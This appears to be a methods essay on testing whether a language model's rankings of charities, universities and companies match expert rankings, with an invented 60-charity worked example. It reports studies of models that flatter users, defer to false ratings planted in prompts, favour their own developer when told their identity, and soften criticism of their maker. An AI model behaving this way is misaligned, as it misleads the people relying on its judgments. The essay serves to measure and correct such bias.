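The GiveWell question names the programs because a charity can run several. Helen Keller Intl provides eye care as well as vitamin A supplements, so a model that judges the whole organization is judging more than GiveWell's vitamin A estimate covers. The question should also give a date if the experts' ranking changes from year to year.

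Rankings that combine several criteria need more work. Academic reputation counts for only 30% of the QS ranking, so the researcher should not compare a model's answers to the last question in the table with the full ranking. The researcher could instead ask the model to score each component separately, then combine the scores using QS's weights. Asking for one overall judgment with the weights listed in the prompt takes fewer questions, but the researcher then can't tell whether the model applied the weights.

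The question is better if it doesn't name the experts. "How would GiveWell rank these charities?" matches GiveWell's criterion, but it could lead the model to repeat a list it read in training.

More factual criteria may also make the answers less sensitive to context. Trhlik and colleagues measured the gap between the average ranks of countries in the Global North and South. Between contexts, the gap changed by an average of 1.9 places for subjective questions, such as which country has "cooler people", but by only 0.4 for democracy and life expectancy. The order of countries within each group still changed, so even a factual question should be asked in several wordings.

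A precise question can't supply information that the model lacks. If the model's training data didn't include how many lives the Well Fund saves per dollar, its ranking may depend on the fund's fame or the sound of its name. The same is true of CDP scores, which are based on companies' answers to a long questionnaire. A researcher who wants the model to apply CDP's criteria has to include those answers and the scoring rules in the prompt.

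## Do endorsements in the prompt and the identity of the asker tilt the ranking?

A prompt that contains charities' annual reports may also include an endorsement such as "awarded four stars by Charity Navigator", reveal something about the asker ("I have donated to the Net Fund for years"), or tell the model which model it is. These details are framing cues if they change the answer without adding relevant facts about the organizations.

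A genuine expert endorsement is relevant information, so a model that takes it into account isn't making a mistake. But if the prompt includes Charity Navigator's rating, the model's answer can't show whether it would have matched that rating if the rating had been left out.

### Copying an expert's rating

Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, measured how far models follow a rating that they can see. They collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies. The first sentence of each report rated the company's stock as bullish (likely to rise), neutral or bearish (likely to fall). Models read each report in three versions: the original, one without the first sentence, and one with a false rating in that sentence. The prompt always asked for the model's own rating. These are the results for four of the models:

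| Model | Agrees with the analyst, rating removed | Agrees with the analyst, rating shown | Agrees with the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% |

Agreement was high even without the rating, partly because analysts argue for their view in the rest of each report. Analysts also rated 72% of the stocks bullish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would have matched 72% of their ratings.

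The last column has no baseline for how often a model would match the false rating without seeing it. The false rating always differed from the analyst's, and GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst in only 12.6% of reports when it saw no rating, so it would have matched the false rating in at most 12.6% of reports. Seeing the false rating therefore accounts for at least about 21 of the 33.5 points. Gemma-7B disagreed with the analysts in 12.4% of reports when it saw no rating and matched the false rating in 11.5% when it saw one, so there is no evidence that false ratings swayed it. It may follow a rating only when the rest of the report supports it.

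Following the analysts didn't make the models more accurate. The analysts' ratings matched the stocks' later performance about 33% of the time, no better than random guessing among three options. Seeing the rating changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

If a study compares a model with the same experts whose rating appears in the prompt, the result is false agreement. Suppose the model's own scores for a list of charities correlate at 0.5 with an evaluator's, and both sets of scores have the same spread. The evaluator's ratings then slip into the prompt and pull each of the model's scores 30% of the way toward the evaluator's score. The correlation becomes

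(0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) / √(0.7² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.65 / √0.79 ≈ 0.73

If the model's own scores were unrelated to the evaluator's, the correlation would still be 0.3/√0.58, or about 0.39. Averaging more runs wouldn't remove this effect, and changing the format might not either.

Ratings can enter a prompt in several ways. Annual reports mention awards, companies quote their own CDP scores, and a model that searches the web may find the expert ranking itself. A researcher who supplies documents should delete such passages first, though the remaining text may still reflect the expert's opinion, as the analysts' reports did.

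### Famous brands and invented evidence

Organizations also praise themselves, and a model often can't check whether the praise is true. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, tested how much this matters for skincare products. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash each had to recommend one of ten products. One came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine from invented brands. When all ten had the same price, customer rating, number of reviews and ingredients, the models picked the real brand in all 670 trials.

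Preferring a familiar brand isn't necessarily a bias, because a shopper with no other information could reasonably do the same. The preference was also usually easy to overcome. When an invented brand had better specifications than a real one, the models chose the real brand only 1.7–4.6% of the time, depending on the type of product. When the invented brand had only a slightly better customer rating, it won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 83% with Gemini, but only 22% with Claude.

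Chu and Hou then made the specifications equal again and added marketing text to the invented brand's description. Without such text, the invented brand won about 4% of the time. With it, the win rates were as follows:

| Text added to the invented brand | Claude | GPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority (such as a made-up clinical trial) | 55% | 69% | 99% |
| Social proof (such as customer testimonials) | 7% | 69% | 81% |
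| Scarcity (such as limited stock) | 0% | 32% | 1% |

Stronger claims weren't always more effective. An aggressive version of the authority text raised the invented brand's win rate to 92.5% with GPT but lowered it to 8.8% with Claude.

Authority claims also lost their effect when every competitor made them. In another experiment with ten products, the models chose the real brand in 20% of trials when one invented brand used authority text, and in 94% when all nine did. For charities, this means an award matters most when only some descriptions mention one. If a researcher uses the charities' own web pages, part of the ranking may reflect which charities advertise their awards.

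These experiments concern products, and comparing a real brand with an invented one is more extreme than comparing two real charities. Real charities still differ in fame, though, and Lehmann and colleagues found that models use fame as a shortcut. Fame could matter more when the prompt lists only names, because there are no prices or ratings to outweigh it.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, added endorsements to options that were slightly worse than the best one. In their hiring task, the best candidate met all three requirements and the others met two. One of the weaker candidates received an invented recommendation from a CEO or an invented career at Google. Such additions frequently swayed models including GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro in hiring, shopping and the review of scientific papers. Some of these choices are defensible, since a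 career at Google is relevant to many jobs and the model could not detect that it was invented. Tang and colleagues deliberately kept the difference in quality small, because models can easily identify the best option when it is far ahead. Endorsements, like the order of names, should therefore matter most when organizations are close in quality.

### When the model already has an opinion

Evidence in the prompt has to compete with what the model learned in training. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, gave six models invented arguments about 427 large American companies, with equally many reasons to buy and to sell each stock. Each model decided ten times per company, with the arguments in random order. The researchers then calculated

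preference score = |number of "buy" answers − number of "sell" answers| / 10

DeepSeek-V3 averaged 0.86 for the largest quarter of the companies and 0.67 for the smallest quarter. GPT-4.1's averages for the two groups were almost the same, at 0.43 and 0.40. Preferences also varied between sectors. For example, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.84 for technology and 0.63 for basic materials.

Lee and colleagues conclude that most models favor large companies, but their score doesn't show this because it ignores the direction of the answers. A model that always recommended selling would also score 1, and one that chose by coin flip would average about 0.25, since ten flips rarely split evenly. The score does show that DeepSeek-V3 answered more consistently about the largest companies, perhaps because its training data included more about them.

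In the same study, models nearly always gave up an earlier preference when every argument in the prompt contradicted it. When even a few arguments supported the preference, models often kept it, although most of the arguments opposed it. Models with the strongest preferences were the least likely to change them.

An endorsement may therefore affect a famous charity less than an obscure one, because the model's assessment of the famous charity is already firm. That would make false agreement hard to notice, since it would occur mainly with charities about which the model otherwise produces little information.

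### Agreeing with the asker and adapting to the asker

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tilt its answer toward what the asker seems to believe or want. A model prone to sycophancy isn't necessarily prone to deferring to experts, so a study needs to test the two separately. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) states in its subtitle that they "are not interchangeable".

An answer can change with the asker without being sycophantic. Someone who mostly cares about animals should get different recommendations from someone who mostly cares about malaria. But "Which charity saves more lives per dollar?" has the same correct answer for both of them. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), a study of financial tasks, defines sycophancy as a model's willingness to make mistakes it would not have made without knowing about the user. In *High-Stakes Personalization* (2026), a good investment adviser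 respects the investor's tolerance for risk but objects when the evidence contradicts the investor's beliefs.

A large shift in the answers can therefore be harmless. In *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026), researchers changed only a household's answer to a question about risk. This moved the share of savings that models recommended putting into stocks by 10.5–16.3 percentage points on average, compared with 0.6–4.2 points when the researchers repeated the same prompt. People who accept more risk should generally hold more stocks, so much of this shift is what a client would want. The shift may still be too large, because a one-step difference in the risk answer changed the models' advice 1.9 to 2.7 times as much as it changed what real households hold, though the researchers warn that this comparison is weak.

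When someone asks a vague question about charities, it is hard to tell whether the ranking is biased toward the asker's charity or reasonably reflects the asker's values. If a donor to the Net Fund asks which charity is "best", a higher rank for the Net Fund may reflect a reasonable inference that this donor cares about preventing malaria. That inference doesn't justify a higher rank if the donor asks about lives saved per dollar.

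### How training can produce sycophancy

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In instruction tuning, it learns from examples of requests paired with good answers. In preference training, it learns to give answers that people prefer, or that a model trained on people's choices rates highly.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training and found most of the sycophancy in place before the last stage. Sycophancy is usually attributed to that last stage because people often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them, so training rewards agreement even when nobody intended it to. The paper used three tests, which measure how often a model sides with a user who has just described their own views, whether it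 abandons a correct answer under pressure, and whether it flatters people who ask for advice.

Every model's sycophancy score after instruction tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In the test with users' views, the models sided with the user 71–72% of the time after pre-training alone, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing between the two possible answers.

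Pre-training might have this effect because, in ordinary text, a statement of someone's views is usually followed by text that fits those views. That would be imitation rather than an attempt to please. The largest of the three models has only 8 billion parameters, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train on different data, so preference training may matter more for their models.

### How much answers shift with the asker

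*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) measured sycophancy in chatbot conversations with 1,500 people. Participants made decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money, and said which way they were leaning before they talked to the chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to bring up an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 102 other models, which were on average about as sycophantic as the chatbot. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

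Even so, the conversations moved participants with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. The chatbot's advice was slanted, but it also contained facts and objections that participants hadn't considered. The slant may matter more in a study of rankings, where the researcher records the model's answer and nobody discounts it. But a model can give a donor more arguments for the Net Fund and still rank it fourth, so the 29 points don't measure how far a ranking would move.

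Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models with and without a user profile that included age, job, health and preferences. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 100, with higher scores for less sycophancy. Adding the profile lowered GPT-5.4's score from 76 to 10 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 49 to 1. Eleven of the 13 models lost more than half their score. GPT-5.4-mini held up best, falling from 99.5 to 64.6.

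The grader looked for drift toward the user's preferences, so these figures may include some legitimate tailoring. In a second experiment, the researchers reversed the preference in the profile, so that a user who had favored A now favored B, and 94.8% of the answers switched sides. Most of these answers evidently depended on the preference itself, not just on the presence of a profile. But the sample seems to have consisted of questions that had already produced sycophantic answers, so the 94.8% rate does not apply to questions in general.

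Sycophancy can also take the form of evasion. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared how models judged an opinion independently with how they replied to the person who held it. When Llama had disagreed with an opinion, it softened this to partial agreement in 46.8% of its replies to that person. GPT-5 stopped taking sides in 17.6% of such cases. In a study of charities that allows a neutral option, the same tendency would produce more "equal" answers when a donor asks, which could look like a lack of preference.

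Not all tests find large effects. In *The Price of Agreement*, models changed some correct answers when users contradicted them, but their performance on financial tasks fell only slightly to moderately.

### If the asker has a stake in the organization

A search of recent papers found no experiment in which the asker owned, worked for or donated to an organization that the model was rating. The closest evidence is earlier research, summarized in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), in which models gave more favorable feedback on a piece of work when users said it was their own. Models might similarly rate a charity higher when its founder asks, but the finding may not carry over, because feedback on someone's writing calls for tact that a ranking doesn't.

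A researcher could test this by having a supporter, a critic and a neutral person ask the same question, with one more version as a control:

| Asker | Sentence before "Which saves more lives per dollar, the Net Fund or the Vitamin Fund?" |
|---|---|
| Neutral | (none) |
| Supporter | I have donated to the Net Fund for years. |
| Critic | I have refused to donate to the Net Fund for years. |
| Control | A stranger has donated to the Net Fund for years. |

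Suppose the model picks the Net Fund 60% of the time for the neutral asker, 75% for the supporter and 40% for the critic. The log-odds are 0.41, 1.10 and −0.41. Half the difference between the supporter's and the critic's log-odds is (1.10 + 0.41)/2, or about 0.75. This is larger than the Net Fund's lead of 0.41 with the neutral asker, so the winner depends on who asks.

The control matters because the supporter's sentence both reveals the asker's opinion and mentions the Net Fund one extra time. If the Net Fund gains as much when the donor is a stranger, the extra mention or the donation itself explains the change, rather than sycophancy toward the asker. Earlier research cited in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) found that "I believe" and "They believe" lead to different amounts of sycophancy, so the two versions will probably give different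 results.

The supporter and the critic shouldn't give reasons, because a reason such as "their nets wear out quickly" is information about the charity. An employee is harder to interpret than a donor because employees may know things about their charity that outsiders don't. The researcher should also use both name orders and give the Vitamin Fund its own supporters and critics. With a longer list, the researcher can give each charity a supporter and a critic in turn and report the average number of places a charity gains or loses.

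### Preferences that stay the same across users

Some preferences seem to depend little on who is asking. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu et al., 2026) introduced ChoiceEval, a test with 2,070 questions on ten topics such as hotel chains, electric cars and universities. The questions reflect nine types of user, including people on a tight budget, people concerned about the environment and people who want the latest technology. The researchers took up to five recommendations from each answer by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

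On average across topics, the organization each model named most often appeared in 70–76% of that model's answers. Tesla appeared in about 90% of each model's answers about electric cars. Stanford was the university every model named most often, appearing in 85% of Gemini's answers, 64% of GPT-4o's and 48% of DeepSeek's.

Rienecker and colleagues compared regions using the natural logarithm of the ratio between their numbers of recommendations, averaged over the nine types of user. For American and European universities, this was 2.15 for GPT-4o, or about 8.6 American universities for every European one. By comparison, the top ten of the 2025 QS ranking contained four American universities and five European ones. The ratio was even higher for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at about 13, so a bias toward the developer's own country can't be the whole explanation.

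These results count against the idea that models simply tell people what they want to hear. But they don't test sycophancy directly, because the type of user appeared only in the wording of the question, never in a statement such as "I studied in Europe" or "I own a Tesla". Many of the questions didn't use QS's criteria, and a model might reasonably guess that a person writing in English wants to study in an English-speaking country. The researchers collected the answers in March 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

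### When the model knows which model it is

A model can also favor itself and the company that made it. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words, such as "love" and "war", and asked them to write one of two names next to each. If a model puts its own name next to every pleasant word and its rival's next to every unpleasant one, it scores 1. A model without a preference scores about 0.5.

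On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o scored 0.98 for GPT over Gemini. The preference vanished when the researchers used OpenAI's API, the interface through which programs send prompts to a model. One difference is that the website seems to add a hidden instruction that begins by telling the model that it is ChatGPT. The researchers therefore added a single line about the model's identity to the API prompts, and in some cases the line was false:

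| What the API prompt told GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | OpenAI over Google |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its identity | 0.53 | (not reported) |
| That it was ChatGPT | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| That it was the competing model | 0.002 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o favored whichever company the prompt said had made it. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern less strongly, scoring 0.85 for Google over OpenAI when given its true identity and 0.44 when given a false one. The models also favored an invented company when the prompt said they were a fictional model made by that company.

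These scores exaggerate how much a company's rank would change, because the task forces the model to write one of the two names next to every word. Identity had a smaller effect on ratings. The models rated job candidates who had praised one AI model and dismissed another, as well as security software and medical chatbots built on one model or the other. GPT-4o rated GPT-powered security software 5.74 out of 7 and Gemini-powered software 5.62 when the prompt identified the model as ChatGPT, and 5.60 and 5.88 when the prompt identified the model as Gemini. Across these experiments, the option linked to the model's assigned identity had about a 66% chance of receiving the higher rating. Instructing the model to be neutral and unbiased lowered this chance by less than one percentage point.

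Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, looked for favoritism in a more natural setting. They had 21 models from seven AI companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and other models graded how favorable each answer was. Some stories are milder than others, and some models are more favorable to every company. The researchers accounted for both by measuring how much more favorable a company's models were to that company than expected for the model and the story.

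On the resulting scale, 0 means no favoritism and 1 is the maximum. The models from xAI scored 0.148, DeepSeek's 0.082, Anthropic's 0.047 and OpenAI's 0.036. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear evidence of favoritism. At each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model showed the least favoritism. Companies may be getting better at avoiding it, but newer models may also be better at recognizing a test.

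The experiment doesn't show where the favoritism comes from. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might have trained it in deliberately or caused it by accident, for example by training on text written by its own employees, or that the model might have developed the goal of protecting the company on its own. A ranking of AI companies might show less favoritism than a discussion of bad news, because the question doesn't prompt the model to defend anyone.

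### A preference that a prompt can switch on

One line in the prompt can reverse GPT-4o's preference for OpenAI. The model would favor Google just as readily if it were given another name, so its preference is not evidence about either company.

The preference may still be a real feature of GPT-4o. Someone who always supports their hometown team has a stable preference, even if they need to be told where they were born before they can pick a team. GPT-4o may likewise consistently favor whatever belongs to it, and the line about its identity may only supply the missing fact. Lehr and colleagues found some support for this when they replaced the models' names with words such as "me" and "them". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash then linked "me" with pleasant words even without a line about their identity.

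A simpler explanation is that people often write about themselves in positive terms, so a model could learn to link "me" with pleasant words. Another is that the model could be playing the role the prompt assigns. Lehr and colleagues argue against role-playing because the instruction to be neutral hardly changed the results. But Xu and colleagues found that telling a model to ignore the order of a list didn't work either, so a tendency that persists despite such an instruction isn't necessarily a deep preference.

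Whichever explanation is right, a study that uses an API without stating the model's identity can miss a preference that people see on the company's website. A researcher who wants to know what ChatGPT's users see should include the identity line. For a comparison with experts, it is better to have the model rank the AI companies several times, once with no stated identity and once under the identity of each company's model. If OpenAI comes first only when the prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, its first place reflects a preference for the supposed developer rather than an assessment comparable to the experts'.

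## How can a gap with experts be checked before it is interpreted?

A researcher can look for most of the effects described so far in one study, by asking the same question in many ways and seeing which differences from the experts remain. The order of the steps matters:

1. Write down the experts' criterion, and choose the expert ranking and its date.
2. Choose the formats, wordings, orders and askers to test.
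3. Set pass marks and decide how to analyze the answers.
4. Collect the answers, running every combination at least twice.
5. Check how well the model's rankings agree with one another.
6. Compare them with the experts' ranking.
7. Check the organizations of interest one at a time, and report the results of every combination.

The first three steps come before any data are collected because a researcher who chooses the settings after seeing the results can also choose the conclusion. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a reanalysis of studies that used language models to label texts. A researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by deliberately selecting the model and prompt.

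In an invented example used in all seven steps, a researcher wants to know whether a model agrees with experts about how many lives each of 60 charities saves per dollar. Two expert panels have scored the charities independently, and their scores correlate at 0.80.

### Choosing the questions

The researcher settles on these versions:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Format | Pairwise comparisons, scores from 0 to 100, ordered lists |
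| Wording | Four ways of asking about lives saved per dollar |
| Order | For pairs and lists, a random order of the names and its reverse; for scores, the scale explained from low to high or from high to low |
| Asker | None mentioned |

In this crossed design, every format appears with every wording and both orders, which makes 24 combinations, or cells. Two runs per cell produce 48 complete rankings. Pairwise comparisons use 28,320 of the 29,296 prompts, so someone with a smaller budget could compare a random sample of the pairs.

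All four wordings must ask for the same thing. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument, and recommends that two experts confirm the wordings are equivalent before anyone collects data. A single faulty wording can distort the analysis. Messing tried five versions of a prompt for a multiple-choice exam, but one didn't include the instruction to answer with a letter. Many answers to that version broke off before reaching a choice, so Messing excluded it. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from about 3% to 70%.

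The effect of who is asking needs a separate, smaller test, because adding a supporter and a critic of each of the 60 charities to the neutral asker would multiply the number of prompts by 121. The researcher picks ten charities in advance and tests supporters and critics only for those.

The researcher also sets minimum correlations, as Jee and Shaw did for films. Reruns must correlate at 0.90 or more, and rankings that differ only in wording or only in order must correlate at 0.80 or more. Rankings from the three formats, averaged over everything else, must correlate at 0.70 or more. These thresholds are judgment calls. If the formats fell below their threshold, the researcher would report three separate rankings and make no claim about "the model's ranking".

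### Splitting the variance

The researcher rescales each of the 48 rankings so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then compares them with one another:

| What differs between two rankings | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Nothing (a rerun) | 0.92 |
| The order | 0.88 |
| The wording | 0.86 |
| The format | 0.69 |

These four numbers are enough to estimate where the variation comes from. Kishore explains the method, generalizability theory, which researchers in education and psychology have long used to separate the errors of human raters from real differences between the people they rate. Applied to the charities, it treats each score as a sum:

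score = organization + organization × format + organization × wording + organization × order + residual

The organization part is the part of a charity's result that is the same in every cell. "Organization × format" is how much better or worse a charity does in one format than on average, and the wording and order parts are defined the same way. The residual is the variation between reruns of the same prompt. The rescaling has already removed any shift shared by all the charities.

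If the parts are independent, the correlation between two rankings equals the share of the variance that comes from the parts they have in common. Reruns have everything in common except the residual, so subtraction gives the rest:

| Part | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | 1 − 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Organization × order | 0.92 − 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Organization × wording | 0.92 − 0.86 | 0.06 |
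| Organization × format | 0.92 − 0.69 − 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Organization | the remainder | 0.63 |

The format row also subtracts the 0.04 for order, because "order" means something different in each format, so changing the format changes the order too. With real data, a statistical program estimates all the parts at once by fitting a mixed model, which can also handle missing answers.

The shares show where more prompts would help. Averaging over several versions divides a part by the number of versions, so the reliability of an average is

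organization / (organization + Σ other part / number of versions of it)

A single ranking has a reliability of 0.63. Running the same prompt three times raises this to only 0.67, because the format, wording and order stay the same. Three rankings that each use a different format and wording reach 0.84.

Kishore gets a similar result in simulated data, where three models score 120 short texts with four prompts. Reruns of the same prompt and model agree at 0.93, but a single score has a reliability of only 0.74 when differences between prompts and models count as error. Five runs raise the reliability to 0.78, while four scores from two prompts and two models raise it to 0.88. Messing finds a similar pattern in real data. When three models judged the safety of 141 chatbot answers, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance, and the wording alone for less than 0.5%.

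The share of variance that a factor explains depends on what the researcher varied as well as on the model. For example, wording would seem to have little effect if a study used only four nearly identical wordings. Chu and Hou found that ratings, prices and reviews explained 82.4% of the variance in how models ranked skincare products, compared with 6.5% for the product's position and 1.2% for the brand. The brand explained so little because the ratings and prices differed so much, but it decided every choice when the products were otherwise identical.

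The shares are also estimates, so they need intervals. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, calculates them using Bayesian methods. It treats models and types of prompt as the sources of error and reports a range for the reliability instead of a single figure.

### Comparing the model with the experts

Next, the researcher averages the rankings within each format. This removes most of the variation from wording, order and reruns, and raises the correlation between formats from 0.69 to 0.75, which is above the pass mark. The researcher compares the model with the experts only after this step. The model's average correlation with the two panels is 0.62 for pairwise comparisons, 0.55 for scores and 0.48 for lists.

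The mean correlation between the model and the experts is 0.55. The ceiling, from the attenuation formula given earlier, is √(0.75 × 0.80), or about 0.77, so the corrected correlation is 0.55/0.77, or about 0.71. Format effects and differences between the panels therefore account for part of the gap, but the model and the experts still disagree somewhat.

The corrected correlation of 0.71 depends on counting differences between formats as error. If the researcher had counted only the variation between reruns as error, the model's reliability would have been close to 1 after so much averaging. The ceiling would then have been about 0.89 and the corrected correlation 0.62, because disagreement between the formats would have been counted as disagreement with the experts.

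The number of charities also matters. With 60 charities, as here, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.55 runs from 0.34 to 0.71, which is below the ceiling of 0.77. With 20, it would run from 0.14 to 0.80, and the researcher couldn't rule out that noise and format caused the whole gap. The ceiling is uncertain too, so even the result for 60 charities is less certain than the interval suggests.

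### How precise is a rank?

A correlation describes the whole list, but readers will also want to know about particular charities. Individual ranks are often much less certain than they look. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) presents software that calculates intervals for ranks and applies it to the mathematics scores of 37 countries in the 2018 PISA tests of school students. The United Kingdom came 13th, but its 95% interval runs from 7th to 23rd, and twelve countries could belong in the top five.

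The method works with differences between scores. For the Net Fund, it has four steps:

1. Calculate the difference between the Net Fund's average score and that of each of the other 59 charities, with a standard error for each difference.
2. Use a bootstrap to find a margin wide enough for all 59 differences at once. The program draws random errors of the estimated size thousands of times, and each time notes the largest one relative to its standard error. The margin is the value that only 5% of these exceed.
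3. Count the charities that are better or worse than the Net Fund by more than the margin.
4. The best possible rank is the number of clearly better charities plus 1. The worst is 60 minus the number of clearly worse ones.

The Net Fund's average rank across the three formats is 31st. Sixteen charities rank clearly above it and 15 clearly below it, so its rank interval runs from 17th to 45th.

This interval covers variation between wordings and runs but treats the three formats as the only ones of interest. If the researcher wants to say how the model ranks the Net Fund in general, including in untested formats, the differences between formats also count as error, and the interval widens to between 5th and 56th. Kishore describes the same choice for models. Scores from three models can describe the judgments of those three or represent language models in general, and the broader claim has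 lower reliability.

Using a single cell would make the interval narrower but not more trustworthy. Messing simulated studies that used one judge and one prompt to estimate how often one chatbot's answers beat another's. With 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the right value only 78% of the time. More data lowered that share, because the intervals shrank around the result for that one prompt.

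The method also works for Bradley–Terry strengths. In *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026) showed this with people's votes on chatbot answers. If each answer names only one favorite, as in an election poll, *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (2024) provides intervals that remain valid even in small samples.

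### One gap that persists and one that reverses

The researcher now follows two charities through the cells:

| | Net Fund | Well Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Rank in the two panels | 3rd and 3rd | 24th and 26th |
| Pairwise comparisons | 27th | 15th |
| Scores | 31st | 22nd |
| Ordered lists | 36th | 39th |
| Cells in which the model ranks it below both panels | 24 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

A study that used only pairwise comparisons would report that the model overrates the Well Fund, and one that used only lists would report that the model underrates it. The charity's rank interval, from 13th to 40th, includes both panels' ranks. The researcher has good evidence that the format affects the charity's rank, but no evidence that the model disagrees with the experts about it. Lukk grades models separately on this kind of stability, based on whether a disparity stays the same when a model rates, ranks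 or funds aid requests.

The Net Fund's gap has the same sign in all 24 cells. This consistency is limited evidence, because a charity ranked third can move up only two places, so almost any error moves it down. The cells also share the same model and expert rankings, so they are not independent. If a panel overrated the Net Fund, that mistake would produce a gap in every cell. A second panel helps check for this, though both panels could make the same mistake.

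Some of the fall would happen even without real disagreement. A charity that a panel ranks third probably owes part of its high score to luck, which would not carry over to the model's ranking. If noise and format were the only differences and scores followed bell curves, a charity ranked third by one panel would on average come about fifth in the model's combined ranking. It would fall below 21st only about one time in 40. Among 60 charities, one or two may fall past such a limit by chance, but the Net Fund is ten places beyond it. Its gap is probably real, meaning that asking the same question in other ways would not remove it.

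The researcher should publish the results for all 24 cells, not just the averages, so that readers can see patterns like the Well Fund's. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) does this on a larger scale, charting an earlier study's results under all 960 combinations of its analysis choices.

### A stable gap can still be an artifact

A gap that passes the checks so far is robust to changes in the way of asking, but the model's ranking may still be invalid, meaning that it doesn't reflect lives saved per dollar. For example, if the model favors famous charities in every format, wording and order, the effect of fame is counted in the "organization" share and makes the ranking look more reliable.

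Kishore built an error into simulated data by having the models reward longer texts. The models' average score still correlated at 0.88 with the human raters' average and passed every standard test of agreement. The error appeared only when Kishore checked whether the difference between the models' and the humans' scores grew with text length. It grew by 0.23 points on a 0–5 scale for each standard deviation of length.

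The researcher can do the same with fame. *The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) measures a brand's fame as log₁₀(1 + v), where v is the number of monthly Google searches for its name. In the charity study, suppose the model ranks a charity six places higher, relative to the experts, for every tenfold increase in searches. Suppose also that people search for the Net Fund about 100 times a month and for a typical charity on the list 10,000 times. The difference is two tenfold steps, so fame would account for about 12 of the 28 places between 3rd and 31st.

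Controlling for fame can reverse a conclusion. In Jee and Shaw's film rankings, films that only critics favored scored 0.22 standard deviations lower than films that were also box-office hits. After Jee and Shaw controlled for release period and the number of IMDb votes, the films that only critics favored scored 0.64 standard deviations higher. But a control like this can mislead if fame is correlated with something else that affects the ranking, such as size.

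A researcher also cannot assume that models favor famous names. Monaco and colleagues found that AI search engines cited the most popular fifth of brands 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. But *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very limited evidence of a bias toward famous brands. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, models tended to recommend premium brands over mass-market ones.

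Another check is to reverse the question. Lehmann and colleagues asked for the larger of two items in half their prompts and for the smaller in the other half. If a model names the Red Cross both when asked which charity saves more lives per dollar and when asked which saves fewer, its answer depends on the charity's name or its position in the prompt, not on the criterion.

### Hiding the name

A more direct test describes each charity without naming it. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Claude financial data on about 500 large American companies and asked for the 20 best-value stocks, based strictly on the data. Some prompts included the companies' stock symbols and others replaced them with codes. On average, 7 of the 20 companies changed when the symbols were visible.

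Some of those changes may be random, since Cuccarese doesn't report how much the list changed between two runs with the symbols visible. However, two of the companies moved up in four of the five repeats when the model could see their symbols, which is harder to attribute to chance. Removing an organization's name may also not hide its identity. A company's size and industry can reveal it, so Cuccarese rescaled the figures within each industry. A charity that "treats children with vitamin A in Africa" would also need a vaguer description.

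Hiding names can remove real information as well as bias. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that lays off 10,000 people, which is a bad sign at a struggling retailer but may be a good one at a profitable technology company. Without the name and the number, a model can't distinguish the two cases. In the paper's test, GPT-4o-mini predicted credit downgrades from companies' conference calls better with the original text than with anonymized text. This was true even for calls that took place after the model's training data ended, so the outcomes could not have been in that data. If a model ranks an organization differently when its name is hidden, that therefore doesn't prove the name caused a bias.

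The researcher in the example tries three prompts. Each description contains the program, its cost and its measured results, in the same format for all 60 charities:

| What the prompt contains for every charity | Net Fund's rank |
|---|---|
| Name only | 31st |
| Name and description | 22nd |
| Description only | 6th |

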